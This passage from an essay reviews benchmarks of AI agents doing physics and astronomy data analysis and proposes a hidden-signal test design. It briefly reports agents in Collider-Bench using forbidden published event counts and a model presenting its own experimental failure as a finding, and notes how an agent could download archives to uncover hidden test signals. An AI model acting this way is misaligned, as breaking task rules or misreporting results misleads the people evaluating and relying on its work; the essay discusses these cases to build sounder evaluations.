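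*Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (2026) describes an agent working on real hardware, a quantum computer made of individual atoms. When the agent wrote its own fitting program, it sometimes mistook a failed fit for a failed experiment. Its decisions became more stable once it had to use the laboratory's program, which retries a failed fit. The existing test QCalEval asks models to interpret calibration plots. The researchers propose a further test in which an agent reads an instrument's status and must recognise that it has too little information. An agent that reports a fault or starts an experiment anyway would fail.

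For cosmological surveys, the closest equivalent is a 2025 competition to estimate properties of the universe, with uncertainties, from simulated maps of matter. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026) reports that a team using CMBAgent won, ahead of specialists who worked without AI. The team members weren't specialists in this kind of analysis, but they worked with the agent, so the result doesn't measure what it could do alone. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) describes agents that explored real maps from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope. The agents found patterns that experts still have to interpret, so nobody can grade the result yet.

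### Which steps do the tests reach?

The table lists the main tests by research step. It omits SciCode and SimulCost because they test calculations that can support several steps. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) cites HypoArena, a benchmark on proposing hypotheses, which comes closest to testing how models choose a research question.

| Step | Tests that reach it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | HypoArena, in part | Tests in physics and astronomy supply the question |
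| Planning observations | AstroAgentBench, Gravity-Bench, NewtonBench | The goal is given and no real telescope is involved |
| Operating instruments | Q-DevBench | The instruments are virtual |
| Calibrating | QCalEval, one paper in ReplicationBench | No test found starts from a telescope's pixel counts or a collider detector's signals |
| Selecting data | Collider-Bench, ReplicationBench | A published paper supplies the method |
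| Fitting | STARGAZER, CME-SpectrumBench, ReplicationBench | Much of the data is simulated |
| Estimating systematic uncertainties | HEP-Ex-Bench | Few other tests grade the error bar |
| Interpreting | AstroVLBench, AstroAlertBench, FrontierPhysics | The first two supply a list of possible answers |
| Deciding what to do next | Gravity-Bench, NewtonBench, DiscoverPhysics | Every decision belongs to one short investigation |

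*HEP-Ex-Bench* is a recent attempt to fill one of the largest gaps. It scores each analysis against an expert's, and distinguishes accurate analyses from biased or overconfident ones. The paper suggests adding neutrino detectors, gravitational waves and more kinds of calibration.

### Why do the gaps exist?

Most of these tests use simulated data because the test makers then know the exact answer and can produce as many new tasks as they like. Liu and colleagues can generate a new simulated star for STARGAZER from a single random number, which limits contamination and saturation. Tasks based on real stars rely on published answers, and several of the ones used in STARGAZER are faulty. But a simulation, such as PLAsTiCC's, contains only what its makers put in. A few tests, such as the one in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), combine real and simulated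 data.

Calibrated data are much easier to obtain than a detector's raw output. Observatories often reserve new observations for the team that requested them, typically for a year. The LHC experiments release reconstructed collisions but generally not the underlying signals, which take up enormous storage space and are hard to use without the experiment's own software. Public data can also be incomplete, as with the missing calibrations in the ALEPH archive. Moreno and colleagues add that much of the software inside collider collaborations lacks good, up-to-date documentation, so an outsider building a test would need help from the software's developers.

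Null results are common in research but rare in these tests. Every simulated star in STARGAZER has at least one planet, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent would report a planet around a star that has none. Collider-Bench grades only the predicted signal. But AstroAlertBench includes false alarms, and the LHC Olympics included a dataset without a signal.

Part of the reason is that "nothing there" is easy to guess. To reward a real null result, a grader would also have to check how large a signal the analysis could have missed. In a search for planets around a star, a useful answer might be that no planet with a period under 100 days changes the star's velocity by more than 1 metre per second. That limit depends on assumptions about the noise, so two careful astronomers could give different values. Test makers avoid such disagreements by specifying the task completely. In *HEPTABench*,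 for example, the prompt for a search for long-lived particles specifies everything needed for a unique answer, including the detector's geometry and the number of events that counts as a detection.

Most tests last minutes or hours, whereas Moreno and colleagues say a typical collider analysis takes years. The most obvious reason for keeping tests short is cost. Wang and colleagues say the price of running the models was the main limit on their benchmark, which has only 35 test cases of two hours each. Computing can also be expensive. The simulations and catalogues behind gwBenchmarks took more than 500 million core-hours to produce, or about 57,000 years on one processor core. Agents can reuse those results, but a project that needed new simulations of this kind could cost too much to repeat for every model.

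Long projects are also hard to grade because they have no single correct path. A physicist may spend three months on a method, find that it doesn't work and switch to another. An agent that gives up on a method after a day may have shown good judgement or missed the solution, and often a grader can find out which only by continuing the work.

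## How strong is the case for testing models on raw data?

The gaps in existing tests would matter less if scores on finished problems already showed how well a model handles data. Liu and colleagues built STARGAZER, their planet-finding benchmark, because they saw no existing test of "end-to-end reasoning from raw measurements to physical interpretation". Ren and colleagues make a similar case for telescope images and spectra. Neither group sets the argument out formally, but it needs three premises:

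1. Scientific conclusions depend on judgements that someone has already made by the time a problem has one correct answer.
2. A model's score on finished problems doesn't reveal how well it makes those judgements.
3. Test makers can grade work on data fairly.

### From data to phenomena

The philosophy paper *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) argues that scientific theories explain phenomena but usually not data, contrary to the common view that theories explain what people observe. Data are records such as photographs of particle tracks or lists of reaction times. Phenomena are "relatively stable and general features of the world" (quoted in *Making contact with observations*, Votsis, 2010).

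The melting point of lead, 327°C, is a phenomenon. Thermometer readings of melting lead are data, and they scatter around that value because of impurities in the lead, errors in the thermometer and errors in reading it. A theory of metals may explain why lead melts at 327°C, but not why the third reading was 326.4°C. To get from the readings to the melting point, someone has to decide which readings to discard and whether the remaining errors average out.

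For the star GJ 581, the velocities are the data from which astronomers infer phenomena such as planets. They couldn't use the equations for orbits to determine whether the disputed signal came from a planet or from the star itself. Most question sets start with the phenomena and test only the theoretical reasoning that follows, so the first premise is sound.

Critics of Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena argued that phenomena depend on theory too, and *Data and phenomena* (Woodward, 2011) defended the distinction. If the critics are right, judgement matters even more, because investigators' theories influence what they find in the data. But grading also becomes harder, because two competent analysts could reach different conclusions from the same measurements.

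A good test has to include the evidence needed for the judgement it tests. Calibrated data often contain that evidence, such as the hydrogen line in GJ 581's spectrum. The rawest data don't necessarily make the best test, because an agent given a telescope's electron counts might spend most of its time on calibration, which existing software already handles.

### Do question scores predict work on data?

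Ren and colleagues say that performance on their astronomy tasks was "uncorrelated with general benchmark rankings". They tested six models, which is too few to support this claim. Even if the measured correlation between two sets of scores is exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is about

± tanh[1.96 / √(n − 3)],

where n is the number of models. This gives ±0.81 for six models and ±0.70 for the eight in STARGAZER, so a strong correlation could exist without showing up. Narrowing the range to ±0.3 would take about 43 models. The formula also treats the models as independent, although several come from the same company.

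Small differences in scores on the older tests also can't predict much when all the leading models score close to 90%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are less than half a point apart on AstroMLab's multiple-choice questions, but 18 points apart on classifying light curves.

When models differ more in general ability, their ranking does seem to carry over to physics benchmarks. On Collider-Bench, OpenAI's and Anthropic's large models did better than their small ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The same two models had the highest pass rates on FrontierPhysics, where agents carry out whole research projects.

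The second premise is therefore probably false if it means that models' scores on questions are unrelated to how well they work with data, but much more plausible if it means that a high score doesn't guarantee good work with data. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on TheoPhysEval's set calculations than on FrontierPhysics.

Evidence from outside physics points the same way. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, tested six models on its own employees' work in a November study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the models met the standard expected of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but Fable met about 82% of the standard on average and Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble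 picking out the key findings.

An October version of the study, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), agreed better with the index. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%, and their index scores were also close, at 166 and 169. That version had 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. If a model's score typically varies by 25 points from task to task, two equally good models could easily differ by 10 points over 11 tasks. The 17-point gap in November may therefore be partly due to chance, if that study was a similar size.

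In one failure in the October study, GPT-6 Astra clearly confused data with phenomena. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone writing an exam question about the same experiment would probably have specified whether the token limit was adequate.

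Epoch's tasks include graphic design and research on data centres, but no physics. The models did relatively well on data analysis with a clear goal, but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. This suggests that data are not what makes work hard for models. It supports testing judgement, but a test could use real measurements and still require very little judgement.

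### Where can the right answer come from?

To grade work on data, a test maker needs a reference answer or an expert who can judge without one. There are five main options.

| Source of the verdict | Strength | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The answer is exact, and new cases are cheap | It lacks any effects its makers left out |
| Signal hidden in real data | The answer is exact and the noise is real | The hidden signal may contain mistakes, or the data may contain other real signals |
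| Published value | It comes from real research | It may be wrong, out of date or in the training data |
| Independent reanalysis | It shows how much the answer depends on the analyst | All the analysts may share a wrong assumption |
| Expert review | Experts can judge methods and null results | Experts disagree and can overlook mistakes |

Physicists tried hiding a signal in real data on a large scale in 2010. The LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy measure gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze space as they pass. According to LIGO, the analysts agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add "zero, one, or maybe more" signals, and that the answer would stay in an envelope until the searches were complete. Because the number could be zero, the analysts couldn't assume there was anything to find.

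On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded what looked like two dense objects, such as black holes, spiralling together. The physicists alerted four robotic telescopes and the Swift space telescope, which found no matching flash. Using a search for such pairs, the physicists estimated that noise would produce a similar signal less than once in 7,000 years. Using another search, for bursts of any shape, they estimated about once in three years, which was too often to count as a detection.

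The team wrote a discovery paper anyway. On 14 March 2011, nearly six months after the event, LIGO's leaders revealed that the signal was fake, according to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*.

According to slides from LIGO (2017), the possibility of a hidden signal also gave scientists a reason to doubt their first impression, whether they wanted to believe the event was real or were inclined to dismiss it as a probable fake. Most benchmarks don't create this doubt, because every task has something to find.

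The exercise also tested judgement about what to claim. In *Big Dig*, one of the review's leaders recalls working out which statements the data could support, such as that one of the objects was a neutron star. The exercise was the first realistic test of the programs that LIGO and Virgo used to estimate a source's properties.

However, the fake signal had faults. Its creators used old software that reversed the sign of one data stream. They also used a less accurate approximation of the wave than the analysts did. The analysts nicknamed the event the "Big Dog" because they placed it in the constellation Canis Major, but Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* says this position was wrong. The reversed sign may be the reason, since the position depends on comparing the detectors' signals, but an automatic grader would have counted the error against the analysts.

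Another weakness is that such signals are hard to keep secret. A LIGO technical note describes them as "only blind by convention", because any member willing to break the rules could find traces of them. The scientists apparently followed the rules, but agents may not, since some agents in Collider-Bench used published event counts although their instructions forbade it. No one can reuse the 2010 signal as a secret test, because GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* now lists when it occurred.

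A hidden signal also tests only the steps that come after it enters the data. LIGO could add signals at the detectors, so the signals passed through the whole analysis. If a test maker instead adds a planet's signal to a finished table of velocities, the test doesn't measure whether the agent can extract velocities from spectra.

Independent reanalysis helps only if it tests the right assumption. Liu and colleagues refit the real stars in STARGAZER, but this didn't reveal that the planet count for GJ 581 was outdated, because a fit that starts with four planets can reproduce their orbits without showing that all four exist.

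Expert review is the only way to assess a new result, but it is slow and experts often disagree. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, reviewers often disagreed even about questions that were supposed to have one definite answer, and they would probably disagree more about an open-ended analysis.

The third premise therefore holds for some kinds of work. Test makers can fairly grade how well a model detects and measures a hidden signal, but they have no comparably reliable way to grade its interpretation of something nobody has explained.

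### Six objections

**Specialised software already does the fitting.** On STARGAZER's easy tasks, an ordinary planet-finding program beat every agent. But such a program fits only the kinds of signal it was designed for. If it treats every regular signal as a planet, it will also report a planet when the signal comes from the star's rotation. An agent can run the same program and then look for evidence that the signal comes from the star. The useful comparison is between the program alone and an agent that uses it, because astronomers have no reason to use an agent that adds nothing.

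**Low scores often reflect budgets, prompts or strict graders.** Some models did much better on STARGAZER with written guides, and on AstroVLBench with a better description of the data. A low score under particular conditions therefore doesn't show the most a model can do.

The effect of budgets is harder to judge. On STARGAZER's easy tasks, five of the eight models passed as many runs as they finished within the limits (both figures were 40% for GPT-5.2). This may not mean that running out of time or tokens was the only obstacle. A run probably ends as soon as an answer passes, so an agent that was never going to find the answer would also use up its budget.

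More computing power doesn't always help either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a new training technique for AI models. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best result achieved only 15% of the improvement from a technique that human researchers published.

STARGAZER's strict pass mark explains little of the low scores on simulated stars. Liu and colleagues raised and lowered the required match score by 10%, and no model's overall pass rate changed by more than five percentage points. Most answers scored well above or well below the pass mark. But this check would not reveal a wrong reference answer, which would make a correct analysis fail at almost any pass mark.

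**Published answers may be in the training data.** Removing a star's name helps, but a model might still recognise the numbers. A signal newly hidden in the data avoids the problem because nobody has published it. Test makers can also measure how much a model gets right by guessing, as ReplicationBench did.

**Simulations lack real systematic uncertainties**, so success on simulated data is weak evidence that an agent could handle a real instrument. Failure is more informative, because an agent that cannot separate two planets from simple noise is unlikely to do so when the star has spots and the instrument drifts. Simulations are therefore useful for ruling agents out, but agents still need to be tested on real data before they are approved for real work.

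**Some theoretical work needs no data.** Theorists mostly work on phenomena that others have already established, so a fully specified problem can be a fair test of their work. The AI-generated proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, for example, required no measurements. This objection limits the case for testing on raw data to empirical research, so there is no reason to replace CritPt with a set of noisy measurements. That is still no reason to treat a CritPt score as evidence that a model can analyse data.

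Benchmarks are useful even though agents have already analysed recorded collisions, because a benchmark can measure how often an agent fails. A physicist might still prefer to see more demonstrations, but Faroughy and colleagues argue that those in particle physics show whether an agent can finish an analysis, not whether the result is correct. This is slightly unfair to Moreno and colleagues, who compared nine of their agents' values with published ones. But they ran most of the analyses only once, which is too few times to measure how often the agents fail at them.

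Faroughy and colleagues also point out that demonstrations don't test whether an elaborate agent system does better than an ordinary coding agent on the same task, which a research group would need to know to choose between them.

### Graders need testing too

Ansari and colleagues audited physics question sets, but no comparable expert audit of data benchmarks seems to exist, even though some of STARGAZER's tasks on real stars have faulty reference answers.

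There is reason to expect more faults, because many data benchmarks use graders that follow fixed rules. So did PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the two question sets with the most grader errors. Comparing numbers is simpler than comparing formulas, but numbers also depend on conventions.

For example, astronomers can describe an orbit's orientation by the star's path or by the planet's, and the two angles differ by 180°. Suppose an agent analyzes a planet on a circular orbit perfectly but reports the angle in the convention that STARGAZER's grader doesn't use. The grader then calculates an upside-down velocity curve. The difference between this curve and the true one is a wave with amplitude 2K, where K is the true curve's amplitude, so its root-mean-square size is 2K/√2, or about 1.41K. The grader multiplies this by 4 and divides by K, which gives a distance of 5.7. It rejects any planet with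 a distance above 5, so the agent would earn no credit for the planet.

Clear instructions can prevent this mistake, and an agent that gets feedback may correct it. But the example resembles the CritPt question that left out a factor of four in the energy. Only someone who looks closely at rejected answers is likely to notice such a fault.

Graders can also be too generous, for example by giving full credit to a correct answer about a spectrum when the reasoning behind the answer is invalid. Auditors should therefore check a random sample of accepted answers as well as the rejected ones.

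Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has started reviewing AI benchmarks from all fields. In the batch that Mantell and Stewart describe, Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and could not judge the other four because they provided too little information. The sample is small and may not be random, but the result is a good reason not to trust a new benchmark before someone has checked it.

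### A test that would meet the objections

Researchers could build a better test from parts that already exist. For planet searches, they could take real measurements of 100 stars, including the velocities, the calibrated spectra and the usual indicators of magnetic activity. They would make two versions of each star's data, one unchanged and one with a hidden planet. For a circular orbit, they would shift the spectrum at time t by a velocity of

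K cos(2πt/P + φ),

where K is the planet's amplitude, P its period and φ its starting position. They would then recalculate the velocities. The star's spots and the instrument's faults would stay in the data, and the hydrogen line would still show the star's activity.

The unchanged version shows whether an agent can report that it found nothing, and it reveals signals that were already there. If an agent finds the same 40-day planet in both versions, the signal comes from the star, the instrument or a real, undiscovered planet. The grader could set it aside for astronomers to examine instead of counting it as a false alarm. Each version would need a separate run so that the agent couldn't compare them.

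Cases without a planet matter because detectable planets may be rare. Suppose an agent finds 90% of detectable planets but also reports a false planet around 10% of the other stars. If every star in the test has a detectable planet, the agent looks accurate. In a survey of 1,000 stars where 100 have a detectable planet, it would report 90 real planets and 90 false ones.

To earn full marks for "no planet", the agent would also have to state what it could have missed. It might claim a 95% chance of finding any planet with a period under 100 days and an amplitude of at least 1 metre per second. The grader could add the signal of one such planet to each of 100 new copies of the data and rerun the agent's code. If the code found only 60 of them, the agent's 95% estimate was too high. This works only if the code contains the whole analysis. If the agent decided by looking at plots, the grader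 would have to rerun the agent itself.

The grader should check error bars in a similar way. If the agent's one-standard-deviation errors are accurate, about 68 of 100 hidden amplitudes should lie within them. A count of 40 would mean the error bars are too narrow, and 99 would mean they are too wide, so an agent couldn't pass just by making its uncertainties large enough to include every plausible answer.

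If the original velocities are in a public archive, an agent with internet access could download them and subtract them from the test data, leaving only the hidden planet's signal. To keep the planets secret, the organisers should use unpublished measurements or cut off internet access, and give no feedback before the final answer.

Ordinary planet-finding software should be run on the same data, and astronomers should analyse it with the same time limit. The astronomers could take a random subset, because all 200 data sets would take them months. The agents should try the test with and without written guides, and with at least two time limits. These comparisons would help show whether agents fail because they lack judgement, time or instructions.

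Each agent should analyse every data set several times, perhaps five, to show how much its answers vary between runs. Repeated runs don't reduce the statistical error from the choice of stars, which is about five percentage points if an agent finds half of 100 hidden planets. Reducing that error requires more stars. The grader should also rerun the agent's code, as in PAPERBENCHX, to check where the results came from.

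Five runs on each of 200 data sets would make 1,000 runs per agent. GPT-5.5 cost roughly $11 per task on Collider-Bench, so at that rate the runs would cost about $11,000 per agent, not counting the extra budgets and reruns. The astronomers' time and the unpublished observations would probably be harder to get than the money.

Particle physicists could build a similar test by mixing simulated decays of a new particle into recorded collisions. In both cases, the organisers would decide what to look for. An agent could do very well at finding hidden planets but miss something in the spectra that nobody had asked about.
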